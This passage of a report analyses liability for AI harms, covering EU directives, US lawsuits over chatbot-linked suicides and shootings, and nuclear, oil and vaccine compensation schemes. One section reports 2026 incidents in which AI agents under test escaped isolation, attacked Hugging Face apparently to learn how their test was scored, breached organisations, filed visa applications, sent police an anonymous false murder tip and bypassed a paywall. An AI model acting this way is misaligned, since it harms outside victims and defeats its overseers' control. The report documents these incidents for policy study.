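The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. It cannot exclude or limit its liability to victims by contract, and a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce that liability.

The old law let member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical products with the same defect. Germany set its cap at €85 million, which would be about €28,000 per death if 3,000 people died. The new directive does not allow such a cap. But it compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury and damage to private property or data, so businesses that lost trade in an epidemic would get nothing under it.

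The families would still have two serious problems if an attacker had misused the model. First, the directive's preamble excludes information from the meaning of "product", and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper defective. A developer would argue that its model, too, had only given information. Second, courts judge a product by its reasonably foreseeable use. The preamble extends this to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", but its examples are lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children, which are very different from a biological attack. The directive would be much more useful to victims if the model had acted on its own.

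Developers also have a defence if even the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. A developer's own ignorance is not enough. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances, and Finland and Luxembourg never allowed it under the old law. A separate defence covers defects that did not exist when the product went on the market. Developers cannot use this defence if the defect came from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product was still under their control.

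A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped victims who sued for carelessness under national law. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. Under the proposal, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk. They could also have presumed, in some cases, that a company's carelessness had caused its system's output. Victims could have sued careless deployers as well as manufacturers, and could have recovered losses that the product liability directive excludes if national law covers them. But they would still have had to prove that the system's output led to their injuries, which in the example means proving that the attacker would not have succeeded without the model.

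### How sure the scholars are

Legal scholars disagree more about what the law should be than about how American courts would apply existing law. By Ramakrishnan's count, considerably more scholars want to replace negligence with a stricter standard than defend it. Yet Weil, one of the strongest critics of negligence, does not want to leave that change to judges.

They are much less sure how far a developer must guard against other people's crimes. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says the law does not yet make clear whether developers must stop their models from playing any part in harm, or whether the people giving the instructions are also answerable. In the pathogen case, this uncertainty would matter most at the start of the lawsuit. If a judge followed the fertiliser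 precedent, the families would lose before seeing any of the developer's records. If the judge let the case continue, the developer would have to hand over its test results and internal warnings, and would have a strong reason to settle.

The American Law Institute (ALI) may eventually reduce the uncertainty. It approved a project on civil liability for AI in October 2024, according to its *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and scheduled a meeting on a draft for June 2026. Courts may follow the finished principles but do not have to. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists Ramakrishnan among the project's reporters, the scholars who write the drafts, alongside Mark Geistfeld of New York University. Ramakrishnan also co-wrote the RAND primer and the main recent defence of negligence, so agreement among the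 three works would be weaker evidence of a consensus than it might appear.

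## AI lawsuits and agent incidents so far, and who has paid

The injury lawsuits brought against AI companies so far concern suicides, killings and two mass shootings, and most involve ChatGPT or the chatbot service Character.AI. By late October 2026, there was no report of a court ordering OpenAI or Character.AI to pay damages for an injury or death. Character.AI and Google agreed in January to settle with five families, but the settlements were apparently still unpaid when Character.AI went bankrupt in October. AI developers' own agents also got into other organisations' computer systems in 2026, and there was no report of anyone paying for that either.

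### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character based on *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. She claimed that Character.AI lacked proper safeguards and did not respond adequately when her son expressed thoughts of self-harm (Duffy 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). Google had hired both founders and had agreed to pay $2.7 billion in a licensing deal with their company (Gulf News, *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*).

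In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead, including the negligence and product liability claims. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, but not for those about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment, as Character.AI had asked. But she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so she decided only that the case could continue. No jury ever considered whether the app's design had caused the death.

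The defendants settled with Garcia and four other families in January 2026. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings, and the amounts are secret. Because of the settlement, no appeal court would review the product ruling in Garcia's case.

### A settlement with a bankrupt company

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* describes the five settlements as preliminary. F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, a German report citing Reuters, says they were neither final nor paid. The families may therefore have to claim their money alongside the company's other creditors. Disney has offered $20 million for a licence to the technology, which is less than three months of Character.AI's recent losses. Google can afford to pay, but its share of each settlement depends on the secret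 terms.

Character.AI is the nearest thing so far to a judgment-proof AI company, though lawsuits were only part of its trouble. It spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to its chief executive's figures, which Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) takes from the news site 404 Media. It would have lost money even if nobody had sued. It was also much smaller than a frontier developer and had switched from developing its own foundation models to adapting ones that others had published. Its bankruptcy shows that a settlement can go unpaid for months, but it is poor evidence of what OpenAI or Google could pay after a disaster.

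### Suicides and a murder linked to ChatGPT

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in California in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026). Like Garcia, they rely on negligence and product liability. In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and blamed the boy's misuse of it. As of late October 2026, no trial, payment or ruling on fault had been reported. A court that followed Judge Conway would have to decide how much of the Raines' complaint concerned ChatGPT's design and how much the information it gave. OpenAI could cite the mushroom encyclopedia case on the part about information.

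In another case, a man killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. His mother's estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his own estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge to throw out the son's case because it overlapped with his mother's. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge refused in April 2026, reasoning that whether ChatGPT caused the murder and whether it caused the suicide are partly separate questions. He did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

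NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* (2026) counted more than 20 lawsuits over harm from ChatGPT by June. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes one of the newer cases, in which parents allege that the chatbot produced a plan for their daughter to reduce the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

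On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home and then six people at the local secondary school, five of them children. OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June, and the company had banned it without telling the police. She then opened a second account. OpenAI disclosed this after the shooting.

The victims' lawsuits allege that OpenAI's safety staff wanted to report the account and that its leaders overruled them. OpenAI says the account showed no credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone and so did not meet its threshold for contacting the police. Its chief strategy officer has denied that the executive the plaintiffs blame took part in the decision, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised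 to the town in April for not alerting the police.

The first seven suits claim negligence, product liability and breaches of California's business code. Much of the argument is about OpenAI's silence rather than ChatGPT's answers, unlike in the pathogen example, where the model supplies expertise that the attacker lacks. The plaintiffs' best evidence is OpenAI's own warning about the account, which would not exist if the company had never looked for dangerous users. Holding companies liable only for threats they noticed could therefore discourage monitoring as well as testing.

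The families sued in California because Canadian law would give them little. Canada caps damages for pain and suffering at about C$470,000, and relatives of a child wrongfully killed in British Columbia can usually recover nothing, according to the families' lawyers in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026). Where the case is heard may therefore affect how much OpenAI pays more than the facts of the case do.

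Thirty more plaintiffs sued in September, bringing the total to 37 claims. British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for leaving mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026), and the province later announced its own action in California. OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' suits (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026). No ruling on the motions had been reported by late October.

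Global News' *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI* reports that the plaintiffs' American lawyer expects to ask a jury for at least $1 billion. It also reports preparations for a share sale that could value OpenAI at up to $1 trillion, a thousand times as much. Even a complete victory for the families would not show what happens when a frontier developer cannot pay, and no other case so far would either.

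### The Florida State University shooting

A gunman killed two people and wounded at least five at Florida State University in April 2025. Law enforcement officials say the alleged gunman had asked ChatGPT about weapons and about where on campus to attack. The family of Tiru Chabba, who was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court, and a survivor sued the company and more than a dozen affiliates in August 2026.

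OpenAI told WGCU that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged the attack (*Florida Attorney General Uthmeier says state files suit against OpenAI*, 2026). In a motion to dismiss one of the federal suits, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The argument about public sources is reasonable for ordinary facts about guns, but it would be weaker for a model that helped someone through weeks of laboratory problems. The argument that OpenAI could not have known is harder to make in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because it had already banned the user in those cases over suspected attack planning.

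### Lawsuits and investigations by governments

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT. Engadget's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged 'exploitation of users'* (2026) lists the complaint's ten counts: four of unfair or deceptive trade practices, two of negligence, two of product liability, one of fraudulent misrepresentation and one of public nuisance. The state also seeks to hold Altman personally liable. The attorney general said penalties could reach billions of dollars, and his office is conducting a separate criminal investigation over the university shooting.

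In September, Florida's attorney general asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it had added more safeguards (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). Such an order would not depend on how much money OpenAI has, so in principle it could address risks too large for damages to cover. But the judge would have to decide which safeguards were good enough. No decision had been reported by late October.

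Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October in coordinated complaints, many of which echo claims that Meta settled in August over teenagers' use of social media (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the investigation started before OpenAI disclosed the first of the agent break-ins described below. If these actions succeed, penalties may go to governments rather than to injured people.

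The companies have become more careful since the lawsuits began. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters, and OpenAI added parental controls and changed how it assesses threats of violence. It is hard to know how much of this came from fear of damages, because parents, journalists and legislators were pressing for changes at the same time, and California passed laws on chatbot safety.

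### Agents that attacked other organisations

The 2026 break-ins involved AI agents that companies were testing or training. Nobody outside the companies had asked the agents to do anything, and nobody was injured in any reported case.

The largest incident was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents were taking a cybersecurity test that should have kept them isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI acknowledged its agents' role and paused some of its training. A US senator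 opened an inquiry, but there was no report of compensation, a lawsuit or a fine.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, some dating back to April. Harmful software that one model had published ran on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported. At least one victim may have waited three months to learn the cause. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. It halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training, but again no payment to the victims was reported.

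TVN24's Polish report *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* mentions that OpenAI's models also got into government websites in Australia and the United States. The Australian incident involved a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. No compensation or penalty was reported in that case either.

### The visa applications and the false police tip

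In October Anthropic disclosed less serious incidents. One of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department website, and officials processed none of them. One was from May 2026. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the other 19 to August 2025, but HuffPost's Greek report *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates them to August 2026. The department therefore learned of those 19 either about 14 months or about two months later.

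On 18 July, a different model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. A spam filter caught it before detectives saw it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police nine days after that. The model left the name and contact fields blank, according to The Insider's Russian report *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, so the police would have had little chance of tracing the tip themselves.

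Anthropic found most of these cases in a review of its test transcripts that it began in July. It called the effects minimal and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The White House demanded that Anthropic make amends to those affected but named no penalty. On 25 October the company disclosed that Claude had also bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's aggregate voter counts, though not the state's registration system, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* (2026).

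### Why nobody has collected damages from the agent incidents

These incidents happened before or apart from any sale, so product liability would probably not apply. A victim could sue for negligence, but if its only losses were staff time and investigators' fees, the developer would argue that these were pure economic loss. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims sue over losses of at least $5,000, but its main provisions require someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally. A developer would argue that nobody at the company intended the break-in.

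Victims may also struggle to find the right defendant. Suppose an outside evaluator tests a developer's model, accidentally leaves it connected to the internet, and the model attacks someone. The developer could blame the evaluator's set-up, and the evaluator could blame the developer for not mentioning that the model was prone to such attacks. If a customer had been running the agent, the customer could blame both companies, or they could blame the permissions the customer gave the agent. The contracts among these companies might settle who ultimately pays, but the victim has probably never seen them.

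Developers hold most of the relevant evidence. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own but needed OpenAI to identify the attacker. The research group Transluce detected a failed attack on the US Department of Education's website but could only presume that the agents responsible were connected to OpenAI. A developer that kept poor logs, or read them less carefully, would have had fewer incidents to disclose. The number of publicly known incidents therefore depends partly on how hard each company looked, so Anthropic's long list does not show that its models behave worse than its competitors'.

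Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses like these, but someone would have to sue, and the victims here had little to gain from it. The State Department never processed the 20 forms it received, and the Philadelphia police lost almost nothing from a message that landed in a spam folder. An incident that reveals a dangerous flaw may produce no lawsuit if it does little damage.

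## Nuclear power: capped, pooled and insured liability

No AI lawsuit so far has involved more damage than a frontier developer could pay for. Since the 1950s, American reactor owners have faced the possibility of an accident that would cost more than they could pay, and Congress decided in advance how to divide the cost. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which some writers on AI liability want to copy, limits what the industry owes for an accident and requires reactor owners to carry insurance. Since 1975, it has also required them to share one another's losses.

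### Why the industry wanted a limit

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own and run reactors, but they could not get enough insurance. A major accident was unlikely, but it could do far more damage than any policy would cover, and the companies involved would owe the rest. Insurers pooled their capacity and offered $60 million in coverage. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, says that power companies and equipment suppliers would probably have stayed out of the industry without some limit on liability, by their own account. It cites 1957 testimony from General Electric.

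These companies had an obvious reason to exaggerate. The insurers' refusal to cover more than $60 million is better evidence that the problem was real, because it meant giving up premiums.

The Act required owners of large reactors to buy the full $60 million of cover. The federal government promised to pay the next $500 million, and the industry could not owe more than the combined $560 million for one accident (about $5 billion in 2019 dollars). The US Supreme Court upheld the limit in 1978.

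### Where the money would come from now

Congress gradually replaced the government's $500 million with the industry's money. From 1975, the owner of every large reactor had to promise up to $5 million per reactor towards the cost of any serious accident, including accidents at other companies' plants. When the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor in 1982, these promises totaled $400 million. Insurers by then offered $160 million, which brought the total to the $560 million limit, so the government no longer had to contribute. In 1988 Congress raised each reactor's share to $63 million and tied it to inflation.

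The first layer of compensation still comes from private insurance. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts current coverage at $500 million per site, for which the owner of a single reactor pays about $1.1 million a year. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of US insurance companies. The $500 million is a lifetime limit for the site, according to ANI's *Insurance*.

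If an accident does more than $500 million of damage, the owners of all large reactors pay equal shares of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. The industry calls this a retrospective premium, because owners pay it only after an accident. The pool has 95 reactors, one of which has closed, so the total is:

(95 × $158 million) + $500 million ≈ $15.5 billion

If this is too little, owners pay a 5% surcharge. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) calculates that this brings each reactor's share to $165.9 million and the total to $16.3 billion. Insurers supply only about 3% of that total. Reactor owners have promised the rest but need not pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting all of it would take almost seven years.

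If damages exceed $16.3 billion, Congress would decide whether victims receive more. The president would have to propose a plan for "full and prompt compensation", but the Act names no source of money for it. Before payments exceed 15% of the limit, a court has to approve a plan for dividing the fund, so that the earliest claimants don't use it up.

An accident could well exceed the limit. Arceneaux and colleagues collected the worst cases that reactor owners had modelled when applying to renew their licences. Estimates of economic damage outside the plant ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. At the top of that range, $40.5 billion would be above the limit, and its payment would depend on Congress.

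### Whom victims sue and what they must prove

A reactor accident could involve the operator, the reactor's designer, a valve maker and a maintenance contractor. The operator's insurance and the industry pool cover all of them, so victims can simply claim against the operator, an arrangement lawyers call channelling. Victims have little choice, since every other property and liability policy in the United States, including their own home insurance, excludes nuclear accidents.

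In 1966 Congress also removed most of the industry's legal defences for any accident that the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning a large release of radiation that does substantial damage off-site. Victims have to prove their injuries and financial losses, and that the radiation caused them, but not that anyone was careless. Almost all states have since adopted strict liability for nuclear accidents, so this rule matters less than it did.

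Proving causation can still be hard, because a cancer may appear decades after the accident and look like any other cancer. Congress has dealt only with the delay, by giving victims of an extraordinary occurrence three years to sue after discovering the injury and its cause, however long ago the accident was.

Unlike Weil's proposal for AI, the Act restricts punitive damages. Federal trial courts disagree about whether it bars them only when the government would have to pay, or whenever the operator has an indemnity agreement with the government.

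### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The scheme's largest test was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers had $140 million available. They gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and some families returned what they did not spend. The insurers also covered lost wages for more than 600 people and families and later settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

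The insurers spent about $71 million in total, $42 million on claims and $29 million on expenses. The accident had no detectable effect on anyone's health, and its cost to the public was about half of the first layer. The payments are good evidence that the insurers could pay modest claims quickly. But no accident has required the retrospective premiums, so nobody knows how smoothly the owners of 95 reactors would pay $15 billion.

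In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. Japanese law made the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), strictly liable for all the damage, with no cap. But the law required only ¥120 billion (about $1.5 billion at the time) of financial cover for the site, and TEPCO could not pay the rest. The government created a public body to give the company money for victims, and in 2012 it put in another ¥1 trillion and took control of TEPCO. TEPCO and Japan's other nuclear companies are repaying the compensation money over decades, partly through electricity bills.

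Estimates of the cost differ because they count different things. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports of more than $90 billion in damage to the public, while Arceneaux and colleagues give more than $200 billion in 2011 dollars. In December 2023 the Japanese government raised its estimate for compensation, decontamination and decommissioning to ¥23.4 trillion, then about $160 billion.

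Because TEPCO's liability had no cap, victims had a legal claim to the full amount, even though the company could not pay it. If a similar accident damaged three American reactors, each would trigger its own round of retrospective premiums, and the industry would owe at most $47.8 billion. Victims would have to ask Congress for anything more. In either country, taxpayers or electricity customers would probably pay much of the bill.

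### What the cap does to an owner's incentives

Under the American scheme, the company that caused an accident pays no higher retrospective premiums than the others. A company with one reactor would owe at most $165.9 million, or about 1% of the fund, even if its carelessness had caused the whole loss.

Arceneaux and colleagues put the probability of damage to a reactor core at 5% over ten years. If that figure covers all 94 operating reactors, each has about a one-in-19,000 chance of core damage per year. If a precaution halved that chance at one reactor, and every such accident caused $56.8 billion in harm, the precaution would save society about $1.5 million a year in expected harm but save the reactor's owner only about $4,400 a year in expected retrospective premiums.

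Owners have stronger reasons than this to avoid accidents. An accident can destroy a reactor worth billions of dollars, and the owner then has to clean it up. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, almost 14 times what the insurers spent on liability, and the Price-Anderson Act covered none of it.

### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics argue that the cap subsidises nuclear power, because owners don't have to insure against the largest accidents. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that the subsidy was worth about $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, and about $22 million after Congress raised the industry's share in 1988. In 1998 Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation and put the later figure at about $2.3 million.

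The estimates differ so widely because nobody sells insurance for this part of the loss. The economists had to extrapolate from the premiums for the small first layer to accidents far larger than any insurer covered, so a modest change in how they interpreted those premiums changed the result enormously.

Engineering estimates have the same problem. With the one-in-19,000 figure, if one core accident in ten did $56.8 billion of damage and the rest stayed below the cap, the expected damage above the cap would be about $215,000 per reactor per year. If every core accident did $200 billion of damage, as Fukushima did, the expected excess would be nearly $10 million.

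All these figures also compare the cap with full liability, as if owners could pay every claim. Owners' assets are limited, so part of the apparent subsidy would remain even if the Act were repealed.

### Inspection and peer review

Nuclear insurers cannot set premiums from past claims alone. From 1957 to 2018, American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) received claims over only 243 alleged incidents, none remotely as bad as Fukushima. According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), ANI therefore models how accidents could happen, sends specialist engineers to inspect plants regularly, and gives the owners its reports and recommendations.

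The industry also has a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which is owned by the companies it insures. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring insurance for cleaning up the plant itself, currently at least $1.06 billion per site. NEIL is the only company that sells this insurance. Its members have to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry founded in 1979. The institute inspects its members' plants and spreads good practice among them. When one company ignored its warnings, the institute took the unusual step of sending them to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

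Reactor owners have good reason to accept this scrutiny. If all reactors are equally safe, the owner of a single reactor is roughly 94 times as likely to owe a retrospective premium for an accident at someone else's reactor as for one at its own. A serious accident anywhere could also turn the public and the NRC against the whole industry.

Trout reports that researchers have found the institute very effective. It is hard to tell how much insurance contributed, because the NRC regulated the same plants throughout and added rules after Three Mile Island. NEIL's influence also comes largely from insuring the owners' property, so it is weaker evidence of what an insurer would do to protect third parties.

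### Trout's version for AI

Trout wants a similar scheme for what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. The law might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the kind of weapon or the target. The developer would be strictly liable, and nobody else would be liable. The law would cap the developer's liability and require the developer to insure against it.

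His first reason for the cap is that a developer's assets already limit what it can pay, so a cap set well above those assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would put more money at stake than unlimited liability does now. He also expects premiums to be unaffordable without a cap. Finally, he doubts that a cap much above about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mostly make them reduce their activity. In Shavell's model, though, reducing excessive activity is an advantage of strict liability.

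Making only the developer liable would reduce the number of lawsuits and keep insurers from paying for the same disaster under several companies' policies. It would also remove a deployer's reason to take care, though Trout expects deployers to matter less as models become more autonomous.

Compulsory insurance is meant to correct for developers' overconfidence as well as their lack of assets. The developer that most underestimates the danger is likely to move fastest, and a premium would turn a distant, uncertain cost into a bill it has to pay now. Trout also expects insurers to study AI risks, monitor developers and lobby for stricter rules. Competing insurers often avoid such work because their rivals would benefit from it, but he thinks insurers would have to pool their capacity to cover AI catastrophes at all, as they did for reactors.

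The nuclear scheme is a weaker precedent for this than it seems, because most of its money comes from retrospective premiums. An overconfident owner pays these only after an accident, so they don't correct its overconfidence beforehand. The amounts are also far smaller than an AI scheme might require. If insurers put up $500 million for AI and five developers shared the rest of a $200 billion cap, each developer would owe almost $40 billion after a rival's disaster. Trout leaves uninsurable risks to the government, through the fee he proposed separately.

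### How well the comparison holds

In 1957 companies said they would not build reactors without a limit on their liability. Frontier developers have trained and sold their models for years without one, so a cap is not needed to get the industry started. It might still be a reasonable concession if developers accepted compulsory insurance and gave up most of their legal defences.

The Act puts liability on a reactor's operator and protects its designer. The operator resembles an AI deployer, since it uses a machine that another company designed, but Trout would put liability on the developer. This makes sense when a developer runs its model on its own servers and can watch how customers use it. It makes less sense once the developer has published the model's weights.

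Engineers can estimate how bad the worst accident at a nuclear plant could be because they know how much radioactive material it holds and how many people live nearby. Even so, Fukushima cost more than three times the highest American estimate. Nobody has a comparable method for an AI system that might help start a pandemic. If legislators capped liability for AI, they would base the cap on what developers and insurers could afford, with little idea of how much of the possible damage it would cover.

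It is also unclear what would count as one AI accident. A reactor accident happens at one site, but a fault in a widely used model could injure people in a thousand hospitals on the same day. Counting this as one accident would make all the victims share one capped fund, while counting it as a thousand accidents, each with its own cap, might hardly limit the developer's liability.

The United States has 94 licensed reactors at 54 sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026). Many have run for decades, whereas a frontier model may be obsolete within months. Even so, rules have trouble keeping up with changes in reactor design. In 2021 the NRC recommended extending the Price-Anderson Act for only ten years because new designs were coming, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). Congress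 instead extended it by 40 years in 2024.

The rules also fit some of those designs badly. The second layer applies only to reactors of at least 100 megawatts. A proposed plant with six 77-megawatt reactors would therefore owe no retrospective premiums and need at most $74 million of insurance, even though its reactors could together produce 462 megawatts. An AI scheme that relied on a computing-power threshold could treat several smaller models just as leniently.

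The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether a reactor may operate, and an accident would ruin the owner's property. These safeguards have always mattered more than insurance for preventing accidents. No American agency licenses frontier models, and a model that helped someone carry out a biological attack would still work afterward. If legislators capped developers' liability as low as reactor owners', they would need another way to make developers careful.

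## Oil spills, vaccines, terrorism, rocket launches and wildfires: who paid

No American reactor accident has tested most of the Price-Anderson scheme. Offshore oil, vaccines, aviation and electricity supply have all faced losses, or the threat of losses, that their insurance and liability rules could not handle. Commercial rocket launches have not faced this problem, but Congress has promised to help pay if they do.

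### Offshore oil

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. Under the Act, a company whose offshore well leaked had to pay for the whole clean-up, whether or not it had been careless. For other damage, such as lost fishing income, it owed at most $75 million. This cap did not apply if the company had been grossly negligent or had caused the spill by breaking a federal safety rule. A federal trust fund, financed mainly by a tax of a few cents on each barrel of oil, could pay up to $1 billion more per spill.

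In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP, killed 11 workers. More than 200 million gallons of oil leaked into the Gulf of Mexico. A senator noted at a hearing that year that BP had said it would not insist on the $75 million legal cap on its liability for damages (*Senate Hearing 111-679, Part 3*). BP also agreed to put $20 billion into a claims fund, which paid out $3.4 billion in its first six months, 45 times the cap, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability and Compensation Issues Raised by the 2010 Gulf Oil Spill*. BP eventually put the total cost, including the clean-up and penalties, at about $65 billion.

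BP had good reasons to pay. A court might have lifted the cap for gross negligence, which a federal judge did find in 2014, and the company wanted to keep drilling in the Gulf. It could also afford the bill. The law only required the owner of an offshore well to show that it could pay $35 million to $150 million, depending on the size of the worst possible spill. A smaller company could have met that requirement, caused the same spill and gone bankrupt. The victims would then have depended on a trust fund that held about $1.7 billion and could spend at most $1 billion on one spill.

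The Oil Pollution Act goes further than ordinary negligence law by letting people recover profits they lost because oil damaged natural resources, even if the oil never touched their property. But somebody has to decide how indirect a loss can be and still qualify. A hotel on an oily beach has a strong claim, while the laundry that washes its sheets has a weaker one. The claims fund at first considered how close each business was to the spill, then dropped that test in October 2010 and still struggled to find a limit. By February 2011 it had paid something on 38% of 680,200 claims. The rest included undecided claims and claims without merit, so the figure doesn't show how many real losses went unpaid. Courts would face the same difficulty if a legislature made AI developers compensate businesses that closed during an epidemic.

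The House of Representatives voted to abolish the cap in July 2010, but the Senate never held a vote. Regulators have since raised the cap in line with inflation. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (2023) set it at $167.8 million, about 5% of what BP's claims fund paid in those first six months.

### Vaccines

In 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and the federal government decided to vaccinate the whole country. The manufacturers' insurers feared lawsuits from so many people, and on 30 July they told the government that they would not cover the vaccine on any terms. Two weeks later Congress relieved the manufacturers of liability and let injured people sue the United States instead (Stapleton, 1984, *Gaul v. United States*, a judgment in one of the resulting lawsuits).

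Vaccinations began on 1 October. Officials stopped them in mid-December after finding a link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and the pandemic never came. By December 1978, people had filed more than 3,000 claims for about $3.2 billion, but the government had paid only 11, for a total of $36,600, according to *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program* by GAO, Congress's audit office. Later payments brought the total to roughly $90 million. That was less than half of the $230 million in liability insurance the manufacturers eventually got, so the insurers had either greatly overestimated the danger or wanted to avoid a risk they couldn't measure.

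GAO also told Congress to settle on a liability policy before the next mass vaccination. It thought the government might save money by taking on all the liability, as long as the government kept testing and approving every batch of vaccine. Alternatively, insurers could adjust the manufacturers' premiums after seeing how many claims arrived.

In 1986, after lawsuits had led several manufacturers to stop making childhood vaccines, Congress set up a no-fault fund, financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. Injured people must apply to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer. They don't have to prove that the vaccine was defective or that anyone was careless, but the fund pays at most $250,000 for pain and suffering. It has paid about $5 billion.

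Emergency products come under a different law, the PREP Act of 2005. Once the government declares a health emergency, manufacturers are immune from lawsuits over vaccines and drugs against it, except for wilful misconduct. Injured people can apply to a separate taxpayer-financed fund, which pays nothing for pain and suffering. Thousands applied over COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. ABC News' *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID* reports that the fund had found 92 claims eligible and paid 51 of them, for a total of nearly $6.5 million. Most of that money went to people injured by a 2009 flu vaccine. People with the same injury can therefore receive very different amounts, depending on whether the vaccine they took was a routine or an emergency one.

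Under both laws, a federal agency reviews the evidence on a vaccine before people receive it. A similar shield for AI developers would remove the threat of lawsuits without requiring such a review, unless Congress created one.

### Terrorism

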